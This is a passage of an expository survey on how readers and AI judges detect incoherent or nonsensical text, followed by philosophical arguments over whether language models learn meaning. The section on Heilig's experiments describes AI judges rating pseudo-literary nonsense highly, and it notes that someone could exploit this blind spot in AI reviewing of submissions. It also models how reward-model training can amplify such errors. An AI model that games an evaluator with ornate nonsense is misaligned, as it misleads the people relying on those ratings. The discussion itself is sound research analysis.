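| Factual error | 22% | 3% |
| Violation of common sense | 17% | 2% |

A single trained reader, paid to look for faults, marked about one in seven of the words that the others had between them called incoherent. If each reader had an independent 15% chance of noticing a given fault, the chance that at least one of ten would notice it would be

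1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

so a group can catch most of what its members miss. The low figures do not come only from carelessness. Some of the nine readers' marks were probably mistaken, and two people who object to the same sentence may file it under different headings, which counts here as disagreement. The line for common sense suggests that readers often disagreed about what violates it.

The table also affects how to interpret the earlier finding that, under greedy decoding, a penalty for repeated tokens brought the number of errors marked in GPT-3's text down to the human level. The penalty reduces repetition directly, and repetition is the fault readers catch most easily, so part of the improvement may come from removing the most visible errors while leaving less visible ones in place.

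Dou and colleagues also trained a small model to find the errors. It found 34% of the words that readers had marked as incoherent, more than twice as many as one person did, though more of its marks were false alarms. It did very poorly on self-contradiction, where only 8% of the words it marked had been marked for that reason by any reader.

### New phrases that do not fit

Readers who were trained and paid $3.50 per paragraph still read with limited attention. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid more and recruited 26 professional writers, who spent two to three hours on each batch of ten passages of fiction. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from New Yorker stories. Two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the originals, with instructions to match their length.

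The study tested a popular way of measuring creativity by computer, which is to check how rare a text's word strings are in a model's training data. To score a word, the program finds the longest run of words before it that occurs anywhere in trillions of tokens of text. It then counts how often this word came next:

P(word | run) = count(run followed by word) / count(run)

This applies Shannon's method with the book to a very large library. A low average probability means the phrase is new, but "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" was also new when Chomsky wrote it. A creative phrase is usually expected to be appropriate as well as original.

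The writers therefore judged separately whether each expression made sense by itself, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. "He tended at cloud finger" doesn't make sense by itself. "Alice felt great" does, but not just before a sentence describing her as sad.

Rare phrases were more likely to be creative, but rarity was a poor guide. About 91% of the judgments on the rarest quarter of expressions did not rate them creative. Most of these expressions were unremarkable sentences that nobody had happened to write before, rather than nonsense, since the writers called only 7% of all expressions novel and 8% unsuitable in context. Common wording could also succeed. One writer admired "Even when you're here, you're not here" for conveying a narrator's emotional distance.

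In human fiction, the rarity of an expression had no measurable effect on whether the writers judged that it made sense in context, but in the models' fiction, rarity reduced the odds. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity multiplied the odds that an expression made sense by 0.84 for OLMo and by 0.62 for OLMo-2, the newer and larger model. One writer objected that OLMo-2's phrase "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" mixed its metaphors. When a person departs from familiar wording, there is usually some reason for it in the story, but there may be none when a model does so by sampling from its less likely tokens.

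Saakyan and colleagues also tested only five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two of the leading models of 2025. The odds that writers would judge an expression in these passages creative were about half those for human fiction, similar to the result for OLMo. With so few passages, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. In one GPT-5 passage, a character said the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which did not make sense to the expert reader.

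The researchers then asked leading models to find the expressions that the writers had singled out. The models did much better than chance but had particular trouble with expressions that don't fit their context. Their ratings of novelty agreed fairly well with experts' preferences on a separate set of texts. Such a judge will tend to notice that a phrase is striking but miss that it makes no sense in context.

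### A street in the rain

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He started with three flat sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and he sees a surveillance camera. He then made versions with more and more words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the last versions were almost pure nonsense, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", but the models rated them highly. Heilig repeated the tests many times and consistently found the same preference, including when the models reasoned before answering.

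He published his first experiment of this kind in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. By March 2026 he had tested models up to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time.

An eschaton is the end of the world, and each of the other words in the phrase also brings a mood. A reader who lets these moods build up gets an impression of dread in a modern city. But the grammar doesn't connect the words into a claim or an event, since it is hard to say what it would mean for the end of the world to pool. The phrase has the vocabulary and clipped syntax of serious prose, which a model can learn from text without working out what happens in the scene.

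How badly this reflects on the models depends on what the nonsense was compared with. The plain version is deliberately dull, so a low mark for its literary quality is fair. A critic could reasonably prefer an obscure fragment to it, just as the entrants at Stanford found a meaning for the colorless green ideas. The Star reports no scores or human ratings, so the size of the error is unclear. Preferring the nonsense to a good, intelligible paragraph in the same dark style would be stronger evidence of poor judgment.

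In another test, Heilig added nonsense to an argument and asked a model to evaluate the argument. The nonsense changed the verdict, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Taste cannot explain this, because a meaningless phrase has no bearing on whether an argument is sound. The models also did not always favor nonsense, since the changes went both ways.

After his first publication, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognize them. The same difficulty arose with Marcus's famous prompts. But "literary experiment" is also a fair description of the phrases, so the model might have arrived at it without being taught.

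Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who had no part in the research, agreed that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. He said nearly all forms of reasoning have blind spots, and some evidence supports him. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got an academic journal to publish an article he had deliberately filled with nonsense, and Dou and colleagues' readers missed most of the incoherence in a single paragraph. But in both cases people only missed the nonsense, whereas the models gave it extra marks, and a proper comparison would require people to rate Heilig's own sentences. Shevlin still saw a practical danger where people check little of an AI system's work. If a journal uses a language model to review submissions, for example, someone who knows the model's blind spot can write to exploit it.

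*What is Good?* (2026) weakened one feature of literary passages at a time, such as vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure. Two reasoning models lowered their ratings much more for damage to structure and voice than for damage to vocabulary, which casts some doubt on the idea that impressive words are enough to impress an AI judge. This result and Heilig's can both be right, because Heilig's versions changed the sentence structure along with the words. The models' stated reasons did not always match how they scored, so a sensible-looking explanation from an AI judge is weak evidence that it judged sensibly.

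### Stories in scrambled order

A story with its words in random order is a clearer case of nonsense than a passage about photons and prayers, which someone could argue means something. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used such scrambled stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* to check whether small models were fit to judge fiction at all.

They followed two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each family starts with a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

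A base model cannot follow an instruction to choose a story, so the researchers gave it two stories, labeled A and B, followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always gives "A" a probability of 0.9 would give each story 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. A second version of the test replaced "creative" with "better". The table shows how often each model preferred the intact story in 60 pairs.

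| Model | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, fine-tuned | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Both base models could tell a story from word salad under either question. After training, none could do so reliably when the question was about creativity. Most of the trained models tended to answer "A" whichever text came first, which put them near chance. The fine-tuned Zephyr instead chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, with almost all of its probability on the two permitted letters.

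Nik Khah and Bahreini think that this model takes "creative" to mean "unusual", and nothing is more unusual than a story in random order. They ruled out the format of the question as the cause, since putting it in each model's usual chat format made little difference, while changing the one word made a large one. (Their second question actually read "The more better response", but the two fine-tuned models also passed with the grammar corrected.)

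The fine-tuned Zephyr could therefore still recognize scrambled text. The same model gave opposite verdicts on the same pairs depending on one adjective in the question. GPT-3's response to bonks and quoits also depended on its prompt, so anyone who relies on an AI judge should test the exact question with some deliberate gibberish.

Passing the scrambling test is a low bar because scrambling damages every sentence. A story on the wrong subject can be spotted only by comparing it with the prompt. When the researchers paired each story with an intact one written for a different prompt, no model reliably detected the mismatch. Even when asked which story was better, the models chose the one that answered the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. These judges detected local incoherence much more easily than irrelevance, which Dou and colleagues' human readers caught about as well as any other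 fault.

A judge that fails the test can still be useful on ordinary text. When comparing stories for creativity, the fine-tuned Zephyr picked a finished-looking story about a silver pitcher over one that repeated its prompt and broke off mid-sentence. In another pair, it picked a story that ended with a stray note of its own word count. The judges in this study are also very small by 2026 standards, and a company would normally use a much stronger model.

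### When ratings train the next model

A bad rating does limited harm if a person reads it and moves on. It matters more when the ratings decide what the next model learns, as they do in the procedure that produced InstructGPT. There a second model learns to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. In the usual formula, each answer gets a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

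Suppose that answer A is ornate and meaningless and answer B is plain and sensible. A rater notices the nonsense with probability d and then chooses B. A rater who does not notice chooses A with probability s, because it sounds better. The nonsense therefore wins with probability

(1 − d) × s

If d is 0.15 and s is 0.7, about 60% of raters would choose A, although every rater who understood the two answers would choose B. To match these choices, the scoring model must score A about 0.38 higher than B.

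Training then enlarges the difference. It rewards the language model for high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The best compromise multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B) / β), which is about 47 here when β is 0.1. A model that originally wrote the ornate kind of answer 1% of the time would end up writing it about a third of the time.

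The result depends heavily on how often raters notice the nonsense. If half of them did, the nonsense would win only 35% of the comparisons, and the same training would almost eliminate it. Adding raters helps if they can point out faults to each other, because ten readers together find what one misses. But a simple vote among raters who each miss the nonsense 85% of the time would make the result worse. Asking one AI judge ten times may add little, because it can make the same mistake every time, as Heilig's repeated tests suggest.

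The example assumes that the scoring model can only distinguish the two kinds of answer. A real scoring model might learn to detect nonsense in general from the raters who notice it, or it might learn that raters tend to prefer ornate language and reward it in every answer.

The evidence that training makes prose predictable is stronger than the evidence that it makes prose meaningless. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a model from the other family to measure how surprising each model's stories were. The trained models' stories were less surprising per token than the base models' stories, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by about 24% for Zephyr. Nearly all of this change occurred during fine-tuning on examples, before any training on preferences. The researchers cite earlier findings that AI judges rate predictable text higher than people do, and that human raters also favor familiar wording. Favoring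 such text produces clichés, which can be empty but normally make sense, and are nearly the opposite of the writing that Heilig's models rated highly.

They mainly tested whether the same training also makes a model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge, and they detected no such change. For the pairs that differed most in predictability, they could not rule out an increase of up to about 5 percentage points in the probability of choosing the more predictable story. Training did strengthen the judges' preference for longer stories when they were asked to choose the more creative one. For Zephyr's judges, it also did so when they were asked to choose the better one.

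A judge that prefers predictable text is not always mistaken, because it may just be marking down incoherent writing. In a follow-up, the researchers tried to get less predictable stories out of Zephyr's final model. When they asked for an improbable story, it wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which were no less predictable than its usual subjects, as measured by another model. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did make the stories less predictable, but in one of the four they read closely, a river was on a map and then was described as missing from it. The two researchers rated the stories without knowing which were which, and preferred the ordinary version in all four pairs.

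The evidence from training about nonsense is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human ratings, which roughly halved the rate at which it made things up, so imperfect raters can still improve a model. Zephyr was trained on preference data based on ratings from an AI judge, GPT-4. That stage raised its preference for intact stories over scrambled ones from 88% to 98% when it was asked which was better. Even when asked about creativity, it chose scrambled text less often than before.

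By contrast, Heilig found a preference for nonsense in successive versions of GPT-5. He warned that such a preference could pass from one version to the next because companies use models to judge other models. The pattern could arise if each model learned from an earlier one's verdicts, but also if they all learned from similar text or OpenAI reused the same human ratings. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train two copies of one model on the verdicts of two different judges, only one of which overrates pseudo-literary prose, and then give the copies' outputs to readers as careful as the writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study.

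## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

GPT-3's critics relied mainly on examples of its bad sentences, and each new model made fewer of those errors. The computational linguists Bender and Koller had already made an argument that doesn't depend on any particular output. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in July 2020, they argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Their main examples were GPT-2 and Google's BERT.

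They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and the purposes for which people use them. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, then meaning is a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

and each pair (e, i) matches an expression with an intent that it can evoke. "Open the window!" might go with the intent that a listener opens a certain window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Given these definitions, the argument is short:

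1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contains only form.
3. Data that shows only one side of a relation is not enough to learn the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller make the same argument about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all its uses. They assume there must be some way to test a conventional meaning for truth against the world, so it too connects form to something outside language.

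### The octopus

Their best-known illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

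As long as A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus may pass as B, because such messages are mainly social and B's usual remarks will do. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope. It may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, and reply as B did to those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus does not know what she means. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help in the same situation, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

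The octopus has read only the messages of two people, whereas GPT-3's training text must have included a good deal about bears, sticks and rope. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Their answer assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to understanding, but models also generalize. Pythia-12b, for example, applied what it had learned about "let alone" even to the absurd sentence about the rocks. The argument therefore depends on its third premise, and on how much a learner can infer about the world from patterns in what people write.

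Bender and Koller also propose two narrower tests. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees the input or output of any program. It then has to give the output of a program. In the other, a model gets English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They agree that the tests seem "patently unfair", and argue that this is because the training data leaves out what a model would need to learn meaning.

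The photograph test is convincing about one part of meaning, since a model with no link between the texts and the pictures has no obvious way to match the word "dog" to a brown shape. It is less convincing about other parts, because a model could learn from text that a jumping dog is briefly off the ground and show this by answering a written question.

Children don't learn language from form alone, according to studies that Bender and Koller cite. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Toddlers didn't learn an object's name from a speaker behind a screen, but did learn it from someone who was paying attention to the object with them. These studies are a good reason to doubt that models learn as children do, but they don't establish what a learner could get from text with thousands of times more words than a child hears.

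### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The octopus argument builds on two older ones. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with books of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers so good that everyone outside takes him for a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Since a computer program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

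The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The man, the rules and the books together might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the books, do all the work in his head and still not know what the symbols mean. Testing the man's answers couldn't settle this disagreement, because Searle assumes they are perfect. Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

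In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition consists of more Chinese words. Some of the symbols have to connect to something other than symbols. But a dictionary is an unusual text, since it defines words and seldom describes events.

### Text as evidence about the world

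Most people who write that a road is flooded do so because it is. What people write therefore depends partly on what the world is like, so a learner that sees only text may still infer something about the world, much as astronomers learn what a star is made of from its light. Someone who replies this way accepts that meaning involves the world and that a model gets only text, but rejects the third premise, that a learner can't infer enough about one side of a relation from the other.

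The reply is easiest to make precise for computer code. Programmers write unit tests, which check that code gives the expected result. A program might contain the line "x = 3" followed by "assert x == 3", which stops the program if x does not equal 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions that hold, a model that reads enough of them might work out what "x = 3" does without running anything. Bender and Koller had anticipated this argument, writing that a human developer must first equip the learner to recognize and interpret unit tests, which gives it partial grounding. That may be true of a learner built for the purpose, but a language model gets assertions as ordinary text and can lower its loss by using them.

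In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much an ideal learner could learn about meaning from assertions. Their learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and is always told correctly whether the two have the same value there, which is more information than any real text provides. To succeed, the learner must represent each expression separately, in a way that lets a fixed procedure tell from any two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

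They first assume that each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic without variables. A simple method then always works. The learner goes through all possible strings, starting with the shortest, and asks whether each has the same value as the given expression, stopping at the first one that does. For both "2+6" and "5+3", it asks about "0", "1" and so on, and stops at "8". It labels both expressions with the position of "8" in the list, so it can tell that they are equal.

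The learner still has nothing to connect this label with eight apples, so by Bender and Koller's definition it has not learned what "2+6" means. They also claim that a system like the octopus could not even imitate understanding, but given this result, an ideal learner of simple languages like this one could imitate at least one part of it, knowing which expressions are equal.

The result is different for languages in which the value of an expression depends on its context, as with variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues consider short programs that report whether a number n is less than a number M. Each program specifies its own n, but all use the same M, which is hidden from the learner and may be infinite. The learner can find out, for any n, whether "n < M" has the same value as "True".

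Suppose the learner queries n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. These answers fit both an infinite M, where the two expressions are always equal, and an M of 1,001, where they stop being equal when n reaches 1,001. The learner has the same evidence in both cases and forms the same representations, so it must be wrong about n = 1,001 in one of them. More queries only move the problem to a larger number, so no finite number of them is enough, and emulation is impossible for this family of languages.

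This depends on the strict assumptions that n has no upper limit and that the learner must be right about every n. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. They also acknowledge that competent speakers can still make errors, which their definition doesn't allow.

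The theorem also applies beyond text. Someone who watched these programs run would see "True" or "False" on the screen, the same information the learner gets from its questions, and would never find out whether M is infinite. Only someone who already knew M would do better. The proof shows that finite evidence can leave a rule undetermined, which is also a problem for learners that can see and handle objects.

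Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code because the meaning of a word such as "that" can depend on things outside the text, though they don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) deals with this kind of dependence, using information theory to set limits on how accurately anyone could use a representation of the text to recover what a speaker means on a particular occasion.

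An invented case illustrates why there must be such limits. Suppose that when people say "It's cold in here", 60% of them want someone to close a window and 40% are just complaining. If the transcripts are otherwise identical, the best guess from the text is right 60% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits.

More transcripts of the same kind will not reduce it, whereas a listener in the room who can see the window might guess right every time. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* concludes that models trained only on text should not be used as a theory of how people infer meaning in natural communication. That seems right, but a person reading the transcript is in the same position as the model, and nobody would conclude that this person doesn't know what "cold" means.

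### What an ideal model could reveal about entailment

A more favorable result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that entailments can be extracted from a language model under two assumptions. The model must have learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and the writers of that text must have followed the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Under these principles, speakers generally try to be truthful and informative, so they tend not to tell listeners what those listeners already know.

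A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a speaker who never says anything false has just said one sentence about Rex. The speaker then adds a given sentence with a probability of 20% if it is true and informative, and 1% if it is true but redundant. If 30% of the dogs in these texts are poodles, then "Rex is a poodle" follows "Rex is a dog" with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The last column of the table gives the probability that the speaker, having just said the second sentence, says it again.

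| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability after the first sentence | Probability after itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is a poodle | Rex is a dog | 1% | 1% |
| Rex is a dog | Rex is a poodle | 6% | 1% |
| Rex is a dog | Rex is a cat | 0% | 1% |

In the top row, "Rex is a dog" is as rare after "Rex is a poodle" as after itself, which indicates it adds nothing new. A learner that knew only these probabilities could infer that poodles are dogs, that some dogs are not poodles, and that dogs are not cats. The toy test can fail, because an informative sentence that is true of one dog in twenty would also appear 1% of the time, so a proof needs a more careful model of the speaker.

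For an ideal model, the facts people leave out because they are obvious, such as that a dog has four legs, would themselves be evidence, although these omissions seemed earlier to be an obstacle to learning from text. Real models are far from this ideal. They would have to estimate small differences in probability between pairs of sentences that may never have occurred together, and real writers lie, repeat themselves and pad their essays. Merrill and colleagues also decoded entailment from the predictions of a trained model, but its training text met their assumptions about speakers.

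A model can't learn what a poodle looks like from the fact that poodles are dogs. Whether knowing that fact counts as knowing part of the meaning of "poodle" depends on whether the first premise is true.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Several researchers deny that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts. On this view, a language model could have meaningful concepts if its internal states relate to one another in the right way. Borchmann's *Language Models Model Language* (2025) cites their work for expressions such as "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco", which people understand although they refer to nothing in the world.

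The examples show that some meanings derive from others, but not that a whole language could get its meaning this way. "Machine", "king" and "San Francisco" refer to things, and a reader who knows these words can work out the rest.

A related worry is that the same network of relations between words might fit more than one set of things. "Hot" and "cold" would still be opposites if their meanings were swapped. A consistent swap would also have to exchange "fire" with "ice" and "summer" with "winter", but then sentences about ice melting into water would be about fire melting into water, and nearly all of them would be false. With enough text, there may be only one way to match the words to the world that makes most of the sentences true. Defenders of conceptual roles can say that the words mean the things they match in this way, but opponents can reply that somebody still has to do the matching.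 The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that language models' outputs are meaningless, also reject the appeal to conceptual roles.

The computer scientist Christopher Manning holds a view similar to Piantadosi and Hill's. In a magazine profile of Emily Bender quoted in *Uncle Noam got it wrong in New York* (2023), he calls the requirement that meaning involve referents a narrow position. He proposes instead that a word's meaning is "a description of the contexts in which it appears". When the interviewer asked how he defines meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

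People who think meaning can be learned from text alone often cite the slogan "meaning is use", which they attribute to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Bender and Koller object that "use" here refers to people conveying their intents to others in the real world, not to the distribution of words in a collection of texts. They are right about the slogan, but a collection of texts also records people using language with one another, and the open question is how much of that use the record preserves.

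Borchmann goes further and disputes that language is anything other than text and speech. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that is said and written, and who considered frequency of use its main organizing principle. On this view, a rule of grammar is a very frequent pattern and an exception is a rare one. To use the word "justice" correctly, a model only has to learn its connections with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether this amounts to human-like understanding. He adds that nobody expects a calculator to understand what "1+2" truly means before accepting its answer.

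He concedes something to the other side on two points. Mańczak held that most words can be defined with other words but that the meaning of a few must be taken as self-evident, like axioms in mathematics. Those few words make Harnad's dictionary useless to someone who knows no Chinese. The calculator is useful without understanding anything, which is roughly what the critics believe about language models.

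### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the critics' view its best-known name. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine and without any reference to meaning. They relied on the argument about form and meaning from the year before and added an explanation of why readers are taken in:

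1. People find a text coherent by working out the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it.
2. Text from a language model has no intention behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind.
3. Therefore the meaning that readers find in such text is an illusion, which they create themselves.

They wrote that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They also worried that nobody is accountable for what such a system produces. One of their examples comes from machine translation, where there is at least an original author. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Readers who don't know the original language can't tell from a fluent translation that the author meant something else.

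The view that readers supply a text's coherence fits much of the evidence, such as the meanings that the entrants at Stanford found for "colorless green ideas". But readers can't be supplying all of it, or they would find word salad as coherent as a sensible answer. Something in the text makes the sensible answer more coherent, even if there is no intention behind it.

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went through the key passage sentence by sentence. He found an easy objection to the claim that the training data never included "sharing thoughts with a listener", since much of the web is people doing that. He thinks the text preserves the form of their communication but not the intent. He found it hardest to accept that the output reflects no model of the reader, because companies use human ratings to adjust their systems to an imagined reader. He defines a stochastic parrot more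 narrowly, as a system that writes fluently with no informed intention and no accountability.

Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, published posts about the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. Mitchell's is titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical response, she distinguishes language models from the AI systems that companies build around them, and does not count the systems as stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as a way to guard against treating software as human. The critic agrees that this danger is real but denies that the phrase was originally meant to guard against it.

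Both have a point. The sentence that introduced the phrase in 2021 is a claim about how a language model works, and someone could accept or reject it without any view on how people treat software. But it ends a passage about readers who mistake fluent text for a message from somebody, so the warning was there from the start.

Bender has kept to the stronger claim. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a way "to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". In a debate described in Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, she argued that a chatbot makes sense only because the people talking to it make sense of it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, it makes sense to ask whether a particular system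 is a stochastic parrot, but not whether "AI" is.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase described models trained only to predict text, which are nothing like the ones people use today. Bender and Koller's premises support this objection, since they limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings and agreed that a model could conceivably learn meaning from other data, to the extent that the data represent what people intend. GPT-6 Astra has also learned from images, so the premise that its training data contains only form is false. This doesn't show that the additional training supplies meaning, because human ratings, for example, may come from people who did not understand the answers.

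### Outputs without intentions

A more recent argument reaches a stronger conclusion by a different route. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put it in two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have intentions of the right kind.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

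Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Suppose that Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

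Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" probably refers to Maya, but it could refer to Sita if Sita needs glasses to see that far. If a language model without intentions produced these sentences, nothing would determine which of them "she" refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages with different conventions, so something has to determine which conventions apply. They believe this also requires an intention, although not a conscious one. If Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", she has an implicit intention to refer to the animal.

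They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. A program splits text into tokens for efficiency, often in the middle of meaningful units. It encodes the letters of "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards only predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about tokens. And at any temperature above zero, a random draw can lead to contradictory answers to the same question, whereas the different sentences Sita might choose would all express the same belief.

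Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The encoding of "bat" is identical only when it enters the network. A transformer then adds context, so the word is represented differently in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball. If the representation suited to caves leads the model to write "bat", this seems similar to what happens in Sita. The remaining difference, if any, is that Sita's thought is about an animal, while the model's representation may be only about words. The random draw can't be essential to the argument either, because a model at temperature 0 doesn't choose words at random.

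Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the models' outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. A barometer, for example, does not intend to communicate anything, but someone who reads "rain" on its dial learns something because the needle's position depends on the weather. Similarly, a model's sentence about which train to take may usually be true when read as ordinary English, because most of the people who wrote about that train were right. On this view, the sentence is just as useful if it has no literal meaning, and concluding that it has none does not help us predict what the model will write next.

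### Reference inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen deny that a speaker needs much of an intention to refer to something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this view with the example of Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her statement is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, even though Lucy has never had any contact with him and her only belief about him is wrong. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who were already using it for him.

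Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can acquire words in the same way. In their view, a model can inherit what words refer to because its training data consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They also reject Bender and Koller's premise that the training data contains only form.

In response, Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who helped develop the theory behind this reply. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke concluded that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention can't be very demanding, since many speakers couldn't describe it. It might be only an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that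 models can have such an intention, but see no clear argument that models can't.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a general intention of this kind may determine which language someone is speaking, but not what every word refers to. The example of the two bats supports their view, because English speakers have used "bat" for both. This objection is weaker for "Peano", which in a sentence about arithmetic is likely to refer to only one person.

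Even if a model inherits reference, we learn little about the model itself from that. If monkeys at typewriters happened to produce an exact copy of GPT-3's training text, a model trained on the copy in the same way would have the same parameters as GPT-3 and write the same sentences. But if reference depends on the history of the words, GPT-3's sentences could be about Peano while the other model's were about nothing, although no test could distinguish the two models. Referring to something also requires very little knowledge of it, as Lucy's case shows. So GPT-3 may have referred to grape juice even when it wrote that a teaspoon of it had killed someone.

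### Definitions and predictions

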